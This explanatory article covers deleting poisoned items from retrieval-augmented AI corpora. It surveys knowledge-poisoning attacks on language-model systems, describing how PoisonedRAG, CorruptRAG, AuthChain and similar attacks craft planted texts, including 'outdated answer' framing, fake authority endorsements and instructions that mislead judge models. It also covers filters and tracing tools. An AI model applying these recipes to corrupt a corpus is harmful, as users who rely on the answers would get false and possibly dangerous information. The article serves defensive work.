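# Removing poisoned items from the retrieval corpora of AI systems, and why deleting rows is not enough

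## How a retrieval corpus is built and what it means to remove something from it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from passages that the system fetches from a document store when it receives a question. Companies use it so that a general-purpose model can answer from their own manuals, policies and records. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells a ready-made version, points out in *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work* that its customers then don't need to keep training a model on their private data. The document store and its indexes together form the retrieval corpus. A poisoned item is a false or harmful item in that corpus that leads the system to give bad answers, whether someone planted it or it arrived by mistake. One delete command is usually not enough to remove it, because the item exists as many entries in several places, and some of those places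 are used to refill the others.

In an invented example, a factory runs a RAG assistant for its maintenance staff. One of its pumps has a pressure limit of 6 bar, but a false service bulletin in the factory's storage bucket for technical documents says the pump may run at 9 bar. Every night, a sync compares the corpus with the bucket and adds, updates or removes items in the corpus. One night it adds the bulletin. A few days later, the same claim arrives in different words through a partner company's feed. A technician who asks the assistant for the pump's maximum pressure may now get the answer 9 bar.

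### How one bulletin becomes many rows

The bucket and the feed are upstream sources, meaning that the corpus is filled from them. In the bucket, the bulletin is a single file whose key is its path, such as "bulletins/pump-limit.txt". In the partner's feed, it is a record identified by a number the partner assigned, and no field links that record to the file.

A program called a loader fetches the file and extracts its text. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, each sync skips unchanged documents, processes new and changed ones from the start, and removes those no longer in the source. To detect these changes, the service must keep some record of what it last found under each path.

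The loader then cuts the text into chunks, which the system stores and retrieves as units. The default settings in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide are 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of a word) and an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. With those settings, a 2,400-token bulletin becomes five chunks, starting at tokens 0, 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600. Because of the overlap, nearly every sentence outside the first and last 400 tokens appears in two chunks. If the sentence about 9 bar is near token 1,000, the second and third chunks both contain it. An operator who deletes only the chunk that appeared in a bad answer leaves the other one in place.

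The file's path can no longer serve as the key, because five rows would share it. Microsoft's *Define an index projection for parent-child indexing* describes the usual solution, in which each row has its own chunk_id, plus a parent_id and a title that repeat on every chunk of the same document. Microsoft's indexer builds the row's key from a random hash, the parent's key and the chunk's place in the document. When the parent document changes, the hash changes too, even for chunks whose text stayed the same, so a chunk key that an operator recorded earlier may no longer match any row.

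Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. AWS's sample embedding begins 0.041, 0.056, −0.018, and Microsoft's sample index has room for 1,536 numbers per chunk. The vector store also keeps the text. AWS's *Prerequisites for using a vector store you created for a knowledge base* lists the fields of a row as the embedding, the raw text of the chunk and metadata about the source file. The index also links the embeddings into a graph, often an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) graph, so that a search can find near neighbours without comparing the query with every row.

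When the technician asks about the pump, the system embeds the question as well and ranks the chunks by closeness to it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set this out formally. In slightly simplified notation, each text T in the store D gets a score for the question Q:

score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

f and g are the models that embed questions and texts (they may be the same model), and Sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The system puts the k texts with the highest scores, called the top-k, into a prompt with the question, and the language model answers from that prompt. A false text outside the top-k cannot influence the answer, as Zou and colleagues note. OpenAI returns up to ten chunks by default and up to fifty on request, each with its score and its file of origin. Ten chunks are enough to include both chunks that contain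 the false sentence, the partner's version, and the page of the manual that gives 6 bar, so the prompt then contains both figures.

Further copies arise as the system runs. A derived record is anything that a system computes from an item: the embeddings are derived records, and so are summaries and cached answers. A week after its arrival, the bulletin might exist in all of these forms:

| Place | What it holds | Key |
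|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | The original file | Its path |
| Index, from the bucket | Five rows with text, embedding and metadata | Five chunk keys and one parent key |
| HNSW graph | Five vectors and their links to neighbours | Internal numbers |
| Partner's feed | The reworded record | The partner's record number |
| Index, from the feed | More rows, with different text and embeddings | Other chunk keys and another parent key |
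| Summaries and caches | A monthly digest; a stored answer | The digest's name; the question |
| Backup | The whole index as it stood one night | The date of the snapshot |

These copies have different lifetimes. Google's File Search tool deletes an uploaded raw file after 48 hours but keeps the searchable data until the customer deletes it or Google retires the embedding model. The command in OpenAI's *Delete vector store file* removes a file from the searchable store and returns "deleted: true", but the file itself stays in the customer's account until a separate command deletes it. AWS lets a customer who deletes an entire data source choose a "Retain" policy, which leaves the embeddings in place.

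### Five meanings of "removed"

Suppose the operator finds the five rows that came from the bucket and deletes them. Calling the bulletin "removed" could then mean that searches no longer return it, that no system stores it, that it cannot come back, that derived records no longer contain it, or that it no longer affects answers. The deletion reliably achieves only the first of these, and only for those five rows.

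Vector databases are good at deleting a record by its identifier. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) ran 270 trials, using 18 target records, five vector search systems and three random seeds. In each trial they checked that the record ranked first for a query, deleted it by its identifier, and ran the query again. The deleted identifier never appeared among the top 40 results. For the cloud services they first waited some seconds for the deletion to take effect, and OpenAI likewise tells customers that content from a removed file may still appear for a short period. But the test only checked for the deleted identifiers. The partner's rows have different identifiers, so they continue to supply the 9 bar figure.

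Whether deleting a row also erases it from the disk depends on the product. Many indexes only set a deletion mark, which hides the entry without erasing it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into the database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them through its normal interface. The interface then returned nothing for the deleted items, but the researchers could still extract all 500 vectors from the stored index in practically their original form. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) reports that a graph search in some indexes can still compute distances to deleted vectors and then leave them out of the results.

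Deleting rows does not keep the bulletin from coming back, because it leaves the upstream source unchanged. AWS's *Delete documents from a knowledge base directly* warns that a document deleted from the knowledge base remains in the S3 storage bucket, and a later sync may reintroduce it. Deleting the file only from the bucket can leave its chunks in the index. In the setup that Microsoft describes, those chunks disappear only if the customer has configured a policy for detecting deletions; otherwise they stay as orphans, entries whose source document is gone. Even after the bucket is clean, the partner can send the bulletin again. A tombstone can keep it from being reloaded, since it is a lasting record of the removal, stored outside the index, that the loader checks at every ingestion.

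Derived records have their own keys, so a delete command that names the five chunks does not remove the monthly digest. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with a persistent memory an invented secret, had the memory build a summary, deleted the original record and asked for the secret in a single direct question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced it in roughly two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never received the secret never produced it, so guessing cannot explain the result. The summary was the earlier records joined word for word, so the figure indicates how readily a model uses a leftover copy and does not estimate how often real systems leave one.

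The technician cares whether the bulletin still affects the assistant's answers. A loose standard is that the assistant should now answer 6 bar. A stricter one, which Mukkuzhi and colleagues call semantic erasure, is that retrieval after the deletion should be statistically indistinguishable from retrieval in a corpus that never contained the item. They conclude that current databases fall short of this. When they deleted a record, the average position of the top five results shifted by a median of 0.152, and in 53 of 54 comparisons it shifted more than when they deleted a similar record from the same neighbourhood.

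That evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison record always lay outside the top five, so deleting it need not have changed the list, whereas deleting the target always opened a place in it. Part of the shift is therefore just the removal the operator wanted. The shift also persisted after a full rebuild of the index, and a rebuild from the remaining records should leave little trace of the old graph. The strict standard is still a useful goal, and some systems are designed to meet it. *Lightfoot* (2026), a system that retrieves through a graph of entities and passages, supports exact deletion. The paper stresses that this requires every derived structure, down to the lists of neighbours, to be independent of past changes to the corpus.

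The answer about the pump depends largely on which chunk moves into the vacant place. If it is the manual page, the answer will probably be 6 bar, but if it is the partner's reworded bulletin, the technician will still read 9 bar even though the operator has deleted five rows.

### Correct answers and secrecy

Much of the research on deletion concerns personal data, and its findings need adjustment before they apply to poisoned items. Erasing a patient's record keeps its contents private, and those contents may be accurate, whereas the purpose of removing a poisoned item is to keep the system's answers correct.

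European law treats the two separately. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists six grounds for erasure under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation. They include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing and data no longer needed for their purpose. Falsehood as such is not one of the six. Article 16 provides a separate right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The pump bulletin contains no personal data, so neither article requires anyone to remove it.

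*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for trained models, where the task is to undo the influence of training data. Removing private but accurate data tends to make a model worse, while removing corrupt data should make it better. A privacy request also specifies which data to remove, whereas someone cleaning up corrupt data usually knows only part of it. Removing that part may not be enough. When the researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining from scratch without 80% of the manipulated samples still did not remove the harm. A retrieval corpus is easier to correct in one respect, because a deleted chunk stops reaching the prompt without any retraining. But poisoned items that nobody has identified, such as the partner's bulletin, are as much of a problem in a corpus as in training data.

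The same leftover can thus be serious for one purpose and trivial for the other. Chakraborttii and colleagues converted deleted vectors that were still readable on disk back into text and, for 98 biographical records, recovered about a quarter of the personal names exactly. For a patient, that is a breach if an intruder can get at the files. Recovering the pump's figure of 9 bar in the same way hardly matters, as long as no search returns it. Backups also affect the two purposes differently. In a 2025 review that drew answers from 764 organisations, the EDPB found deletion in backups to be one of seven recurring difficulties, but a backup of the bulletin does no harm to answers until someone restores it.

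Being able to infer deleted information from other records is a problem only when the goal is secrecy. *MemCut* (2026) examined assistants with long-term memory, deleting the disclosures of certain facts and everything derived from them. The assistants then answered fewer questions about those facts correctly, but between 85% and 99% of the facts could still be recovered from what was left in memory. The factory doesn't need to care what can be inferred about the deleted bulletin from the rest of its corpus, as long as the remaining records are true.

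Other leftovers threaten only correctness. A summary that drops a patient's name but keeps a wrong dose may satisfy a data protection officer and still mislead a nurse. Corrupt data also need not be kept confidential, as Goel and colleagues point out, so the factory can quarantine a copy of the bulletin where no sync can reach it and use it to look for reworded versions. Keeping such a copy of a patient's record would be a failure to erase it.

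## How false and harmful items get into the corpus

Anyone who can change a page, file or feed that the loader reads can get text to the language model without touching the model, the index or the company's software. Some of these people are attackers, while others are mistaken or wrote something that was true at the time.

Publicly editable pages are the most open route. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Other editors may soon undo such an edit, but if the corpus syncs before they do, it keeps the false version at least until the next sync. Where the corpus includes crawled websites, an attacker can publish a page on their own site. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) also lists pages tuned to rank highly in search engines, and material from third-party crawlers, where the operator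 may not have chosen the sites.

Inside a company, false and harmful items enter through shared drives, internal wikis and files that users upload. An outsider has trouble reaching these, but an insider needs only permission to save a document. The 2024 study ConfusedPilot examined this kind of risk in RAG assistants. A partner's feed lets people outside the company add documents too. The second copy of the pump bulletin came through such a feed, so the factory's own file permissions did not apply to it.

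Honest errors can enter a corpus by the same routes. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the Swedish research organisation Chalmers Industriteknik and her colleagues invented a disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints about it. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and that the paper was retracted after the hoax came out. A medical corpus that added the paper before its retraction holds a false item from a respectable source, and the retraction does not change or remove the indexed copy.

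Superseded documents are even harder to recognise as poisoned, because they were correct when written. If a manufacturer lowers a pump's pressure limit, the old manual is still an authentic record that the factory may have to keep. It becomes a poisoned item only when the assistant retrieves it to answer a question about what the limit is now.

### A planted page that AI products repeated

In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested a tip that people were changing the answers of AI tools just by publishing articles on their own websites. As he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote a page on his low-traffic personal site about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing the results of a supposed contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described him as an accomplished hot dog eater, and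 the whole effort took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

Germain had received the tip only a couple of weeks before the interview, too recently for the models to have learned the claim in training, so the products almost certainly fetched his page. The bixonimania hoax is weaker evidence of retrieval because the preprints had been online long enough that a model could have been trained on them. Futurism names Microsoft's Bing Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity's AI search engine among the products that treated the disease as real.

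Germain's test is also limited by its choice of topic. Gizmodo points out that Google's data show practically no searches for it, which made it easy to dominate. Few or no other pages competed with his for a place in the top-k, whereas a false text about a well-documented subject has to compete with true ones.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues studied that harder case in PoisonedRAG, which they released in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer and can add a few texts to the corpus for that question, but cannot read the corpus or query the system's language model. The attacker knows the parameters of the retriever, the component that embeds questions and texts, in the "white-box" version of the attack but not in the "black-box" version.

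For M target questions, the attacker looks for a set G of planted texts that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the clean corpus, G is the set of planted texts, and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G) is the top-k texts that the system retrieves for question Qᵢ from the two combined. Rᵢ is the false answer. The term after the sum sign is 1 if the language model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of target questions on which the attack works, which researchers call the attack success rate.

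An attacker who can't see the corpus or the model has no direct way to maximise this, so Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition requires the text to rank among the top-k results for the target question. The generation condition requires it to lead a language model to the false answer when it is the only text the model is given. They use this second condition as a proxy for the real situation, where other texts may be retrieved too, reasoning that a text that produces the false answer alone is more likely to produce it alongside others.

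A text can meet one condition and fail the other. One that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains nothing to steer the answer, and in the researchers' tests it produced the false answer 3% of the time. A persuasive false passage may rank too low to reach the prompt. To meet both conditions, the researchers make each text by joining two parts, S and I, end to end.

The attackers first create I, the part of the text that supports the false answer. A language model writes a passage of about 30 words, and a second query checks whether a model that reads only this passage gives the false answer. If it does not, they generate another passage. On average this took between one and three attempts. They then create S, the part that gets the text retrieved. In the black-box version, S is the target question itself, because no other wording is closer to the question. In the white-box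 version, they adjust the wording of S to bring the embedding of the whole text as close as possible to the question's embedding. A black-box text about the factory's pump would look like an entry in a list of frequently asked questions.

The tests used three public collections of questions, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. HotpotQA has 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and its questions require combining several facts. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages from the web. The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection, planted five texts per question and retrieved five passages for each. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. Across all eight models tested, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. The models, which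 include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, belong to the 2023 generation, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. Later attacks still start from the same two conditions when constructing their texts.

A larger corpus gave no protection. Black-box attacks succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on a full copy of the English Wikipedia, which has 21 million passages. An agent that searched several times and reasoned between searches did better, but still gave the false answer to 52% to 72% of the questions.

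Zou and colleagues also tried four defences:

- Rewording the question before the search lowered success on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.
- Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text's wording is to a language model, failed because any threshold that caught most planted texts also caught a large share of the clean ones.
- Deleting texts with identical hashes changed nothing, since each planted text had its own wording.
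- Retrieving 50 passages instead of five still left success at 41% on HotpotQA, although only about a tenth of those passages were false.

Newer filters that work at question time often cut success much further, but unevenly across models and attacks, as Zhurekbay and colleagues found.

### Attacks that need one document

PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, so when a system retrieves only five passages, the planted texts can displace every correct one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, before poisoning, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer for most of 50 Natural Questions queries. When each attack could plant only one text per question, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell to between 52% and 83% on four OpenAI models.

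CorruptRAG, the paper's own attack, succeeded 84% to 98% of the time under the same limit. Its text repeats the question, describes the correct answer as outdated, and states that newer data support the false one. One variant uses a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the template as ordinary prose. On GPT-4o, the most resistant model overall, the success rate was still 84% to 89%. Strengthening the support for the correct answer in the context cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 14% on Natural Questions, but CorruptRAG's stayed at about 80% because its text already gives a reason for the other passages to disagree.

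*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that relies on authority as well as novelty. AuthChain extracts what a question asks for and the people, places or events it links. It then writes a passage that covers every link and adds a recently dated endorsement from a suitable institution. Its success rate across six models averaged 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. Against DeepSeek-V3-0324, the newest of the six, the rates were 87%, 83% and 80%, respectively.

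These results come from models well behind the current generation. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is more recent, but it tested only small models. Its attack uses a single text that states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly agree on the new one. Success rates ranged from 61% to 91% on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The newest, Qwen3-4B, gave the false answer on 91% of the Natural Questions items, 78% of HotpotQA and 62% of MS MARCO.

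Zhurekbay and colleagues provide the best figures for larger and newer models. In August 2026 they compared five attacks, each planting one text per question. Their own attack, DenialRAG, names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. Another uses a blunt instruction or assertion instead of an argument. The table shows success rates in percent on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, in that order.

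| Attack | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 55 / 66 / 40 | 46 / 46 / 30 | 49 / 46 / 35 |
| AuthChain | 60 / 72 / 57 | 38 / 47 / 29 | 48 / 49 / 36 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 82 / 91 / 80 | 76 / 91 / 69 | 60 / 49 / 46 |
| DenialRAG | 69 / 77 / 62 | 44 / 44 / 31 | 60 / 49 / 48 |
| Direct injection | 92 / 99 / 91 | 54 / 57 / 53 | 34 / 35 / 43 |

All five attacks did worse on the four stronger models in the study than on the four cheaper ones, by 12 to 30 percentage points. CorruptRAG lost the least. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can check a plain falsehood against what it learned in training, but can't use that knowledge to determine whether a fact has changed since. This is a problem for anyone who runs a technical corpus, because genuine service bulletins also announce that an earlier figure no longer applies.

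The scoring probably makes the newest models look somewhat worse than they are. It counts an attack as successful whenever the false answer appears in the response, so a model that mentions the false answer to reject it also fails.

### What a missed text can do

The first difficulty for an operator is that a few items are enough to cause harm. Five poisoned texts in the Natural Questions corpus are fewer than two in every million. A random check of 10,000 passages would have less than a 2% chance of including even one of them. A general test of answer quality would not help much either. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 other questions to the poisoned system, the black-box texts changed none of the answers.

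Reading the texts may not reveal which ones were planted either. AuthChain's passages had an average perplexity of 33, compared with 70 for PoisonedRAG's, so AuthChain's wording was even more natural. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to pick out planted texts, it caught 95% of those that contained a blunt instruction but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the clean material.

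An operator who deletes four of five PoisonedRAG texts leaves the system in roughly the same state as in the single-text experiments. In those experiments, one text produced the false answer on 30% to 66% of the questions on the three newest models in the table, so deleting 80% of the planted texts would remove less than 80% of the harm.

Filling the freed places with true passages doesn't reliably fix this. With DenialRAG's text among 19 clean passages, two small models still gave the false answer on 83% and 93% of the Natural Questions items. The factory's system could likewise answer from the partner's version of the bulletin, even with several correct manual pages beside it.

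### Whether the laboratory favours the attacker

One objection to these figures is that the experiments make the attack too easy. ToxicRAG is the clearest example. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half the corpus was false. They warn against treating the results as measurements on the full corpus.

In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran single-text attacks against the full corpora, with Llama-3.1-8B as the main model. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 34%, 33% and 14% of the questions, and AuthChain on 58%, 63% and 33%, mostly well below the rates in the attacks' own papers. Corpus size can't fully explain the lower rates, because Zhurekbay and colleagues measured AuthChain at 83%, 78% and 75% with the same language model, retriever and number of passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept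 only questions that the clean system had answered correctly, and they checked for the false answer as a string, whereas Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge whether the response endorsed it. The two sets of AuthChain results differ by 15 to 42 points, so no single rate is a very reliable forecast for a real system.

The attacker in these experiments also knows the target question in advance, while real users phrase things in their own way. This difference seems to matter little, since rewording the questions changed AuthChain's success by at most six points on any model in *One Shot Dominance*. Three earlier turns of conversation on the same subject had a larger effect, lowering success on GPT-3.5 from 74–90% to 54–61%. The choice of model also matters. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better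 than others.

However, the attack that Zhao and colleagues designed themselves still worked in full-sized corpora. It uses a single text that first presents the correct answer as the historical record and then reports a false correction to it. The attack succeeded on 82% of the questions in two of the full corpora and 40% in the third.

The benchmarks may make defence look easier than it is in one respect, because their questions cover public facts that a model has often learned in training. *One Shot Dominance* includes a test with 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. When half of the passages were true and the rest simply replaced the correct answer with a false one, GPT-4o gave the false answer in 18% of cases. When three quarters were true, it did so in 2.5% of cases, but adding signs of authority to the false passages raised that figure to 46%. If the manual for a factory's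 pump is private, a model will not have learned the pump's pressure limit from public text. It then has no remembered answer to compare with a false bulletin, and the corpus may contain only one correct page.

Private corpora have access controls, which make it harder to plant a text. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack still needs testing in such settings. All of these experiments assume that the attacker can plant a text, so they don't estimate how often attackers get into company corpora. An operator who has already found one poisoned item doesn't need that estimate and has to assume that others may have come in by the same route.

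## From a wrong answer to a list of items to remove

Suppose a technician reports that the assistant gave 9 bar as the pump's maximum pressure. The operator has a question and a wrong answer, and needs a list of chunks to delete. Much of the research on poisoned corpora doesn't produce such a list, because it aims to keep poisoned texts out of the prompt while the system answers a question.

### Why filtering leaves the item in place

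Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe FilterRAG, a filter that sits between the search and the language model. The system retrieves more texts than it needs, and a small language model answers the question from each text separately. The filter then computes how densely each text is filled with words from the question and from that answer:

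Freq-Density = (occurrences of matching words in the text) / (number of different words in the text)

Two words match if their embeddings are similar enough, so synonyms count too. The filter discards every text that scores 0.2 or more and passes the best remaining texts to the main model. PoisonedRAG's texts tend to score high because they repeat the target question and support a single answer. A planted text with 20 different words and 12 occurrences of matching words scores 12/20, or 0.6. A manual page with 150 different words and 15 occurrences scores 15/150, or 0.1, so the filter keeps it.

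A genuine data-sheet entry such as "maximum pump pressure: 6 bar" consists almost entirely of matching words, so the filter would probably discard it. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that they lose some clean texts this way. With GPT-4 on MS MARCO, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 9%, and the system answered 84% of the questions correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 cut the attack's success rate to 5%, but accuracy fell to 62%. The tests covered only PoisonedRAG, and the filter always received two planted and two clean texts.

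Even a perfect filter would leave the bulletin in the corpus. It removes the text from one prompt, but the rows in the index, the file in the bucket and the partner's record all remain. The filter has to catch the bulletin again each time a question about the pump retrieves it. A program that reads the corpus without the filter, such as one that writes a monthly digest, still picks up the false figure.

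Filters are also often weak. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks against seven defences. Paraphrasing rewords the question. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG change how the model handles the retrieved passages, and RobustRAG gets an answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. Two filters discard texts with unexpected wording or unusually long embedding vectors. TrustRAG combines filtering with changes to the rest of the system. The table shows results for three attacks on Natural Questions, using GPT-4o-mini. The first number is the percentage of questions that received the attacker's answer, and the second is the percentage answered correctly.

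| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Blunt instruction | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 27 | 94 / 2 | 88 / 4 |
| Paraphrasing | 62 / 25 | 93 / 1 | 83 / 4 |
| Perplexity filter | 60 / 27 | 94 / 3 | 89 / 4 |
| Vector-length filter | 61 / 27 | 94 / 3 | 89 / 4 |
| InstructRAG | 57 / 39 | 41 / 54 | 62 / 37 |
| AstuteRAG | 58 / 39 | 42 / 42 | 69 / 23 |
| RobustRAG | 31 / 43 | 28 / 39 | 26 / 46 |
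| TrustRAG | 5 / 68 | 3 / 72 | 4 / 70 |

The two pure filters made almost no difference. TrustRAG stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also seems to make the system less accurate. One attack, Phantom, failed in this setup even without a defence, and the system then answered 99% of the questions correctly. With TrustRAG on, that fell to 82%. An operator who filters instead of deleting may lose accuracy on ordinary questions for as long as the filter runs.

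### Tracing the answer back with RAGForensics

Tracing is the search for the texts that produced a reported wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics as the first system to do this for RAG. RAGForensics needs the question, the wrong answer and full access to the corpus, but it doesn't need access to the internals of the retriever or the language model.

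RAGForensics retrieves the top-k texts for the question and gives them to a language model one at a time. It prompts the model to judge whether each text is meant to induce an answer consistent with the reported one, "regardless of whether it is correct". RAGForensics adds the texts that the model flags to the removal list, then repeats the search without them and has the model check the results. It stops when the search returns only texts that the model has checked and not flagged.

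To see why the repetition matters, suppose the factory's assistant passes three chunks to its model, and the corpus ranks these six highest for the technician's question:

1. The bulletin, second chunk (9 bar)
2. The bulletin, third chunk (9 bar)
3. The manual page (6 bar)
4. The partner's version (9 bar)
5. A guide to replacing seals
6. A parts list

In the first round, the model flags the two bulletin chunks and clears the manual page. The second search returns the manual page, the partner's version and the seal guide, and the model flags the partner's version. The third search returns the manual page, the seal guide and the parts list, and the model clears all three. The removal list has three chunks. An operator who had checked only the original prompt would have missed the partner's version.

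Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three question collections, with five planted texts per question. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. When the researchers added a sentence to each planted text saying that the text would lead to the correct answer, RAGForensics still missed at most 2.3% of the planted texts.

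Some wrong answers come from the model's training rather than the corpus. To detect these, the researchers remove the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that poisoning did not cause it.

The method doesn't require the judging model to determine whether the pump can withstand 9 bar, which is useful for a private corpus. But this also means the method finds texts that support the reported answer, whether they are true or false.

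### How RAGOrigin scores the candidates

In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, reported a serious weakness in RAGForensics. Some attacks plant texts that make an assistant refuse to answer, and the instructions in these texts can also mislead the model that judges them. In tests where one such attack, Phantom, worked, RAGForensics missed 79% of Phantom's texts on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. After the researchers removed the texts RAGForensics had found, the attack still succeeded 90% and 74% of the time, respectively.

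Their new system, RAGOrigin, replaces the model's verdict with measurements. To narrow the corpus to a set of candidates, it first ranks all texts by similarity to the question, divides the ranking into groups of k, and has the language model answer from one group at a time. A second model checks whether each answer matches the reported one. RAGOrigin stops when half of the groups tried so far have produced no match.

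In the pump example, the first group contains both bulletin chunks and the manual page and produces 9 bar. The second contains the partner's version and also produces 9 bar. The third and fourth deal with other machines and produce no match. Two of the four groups have now failed, so RAGOrigin stops with twelve candidates.

It then gives each candidate text u three scores, where q is the question and r is the reported answer:

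- Embedding similarity, ES(u), is the similarity between the embeddings of u and q, as in the original search.
- Semantic correlation, SC(u), is the average log probability that a small language model assigns to the words of q after reading u. It is high when the text makes the question easy to predict.
- Generation influence, GC(u), is the average log probability that the same model assigns to the words of r after reading u and q. It is high when the text makes the wrong answer likely.

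The scores are on different scales, so RAGOrigin standardises each one by subtracting its mean over the candidates and dividing by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is the average of the three standardised values:

RS(u) = [ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)] / 3

Finally, a clustering method called k-means divides the candidates into two groups by responsibility score. RAGOrigin labels the group with the higher average as poisoned, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

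The following standardised scores for the pump are invented for a case in which the bulletin arrived by mistake and nobody had tuned it to match this question.

| Candidate | ES′ | SC′ | GC′ | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two bulletin chunks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Partner's version | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Manual page | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Each of the eight other chunks | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

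The three false chunks average 1.5, and the eight unrelated ones average −0.6. The manual page scores 0.6, which is closer to the false chunks' average, so k-means puts it in the poisoned group. Two of the three scores measure relevance to the question, and the correct page is as relevant as the false one.

In the published tests, RAGOrigin rarely confused clean texts with planted ones, probably because the attackers built their texts around the target question, which made those texts stand out even from relevant clean ones. Across nine attacks and five question collections, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidates and missed fewer than 1% of the planted texts. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. But all these tests used deliberate attacks, so the error rates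 for honest mistakes and superseded documents remain unknown.

RAGOrigin combines three scores, which helps when one of them fails. In one test, the false answer appeared only when two planted texts reached the prompt together, so neither looked very harmful alone. RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of the planted texts.

The candidate set must also extend beyond the top-k retrieved texts. When Zhang and colleagues restricted RAGOrigin to the top five, it missed 48% of the poisoned texts from the black-box PoisonedRAG attack. RAGOrigin uses K-means to split the candidates into two groups, so even if all five are poisoned, it will label some of them as clean.

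### When the corpus has changed since the answer

RAGOrigin depends on a contrast between poisoned and clean texts, so an attacker might try to remove that contrast. Zhang and colleagues considered an attacker with full access to the corpus, such as a malicious administrator, who deletes every text that contains the correct answer. RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of the planted texts and flagged no clean ones. The unrelated texts left in the corpus were apparently enough for the comparison.

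A corpus can also change for legitimate reasons between the wrong answer and the investigation. To simulate this, the researchers added ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer but before the trace. RAGOrigin still found all the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones.

That test only added texts. If the bulletin had been edited or removed from the corpus before the trace, a search of the current corpus could not show what the model had read, so the operator would need a record of the original prompt.

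### Finding the false sentence inside a chunk

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that starts from such a record. It logs the question, the retrieved chunks and their positions in the prompt, the exact prompt, and the answer, then uses this log to locate the false passage inside a chunk. This matters when someone has changed one figure in a genuine manual, because deleting the whole chunk would also delete the correct instructions around it.

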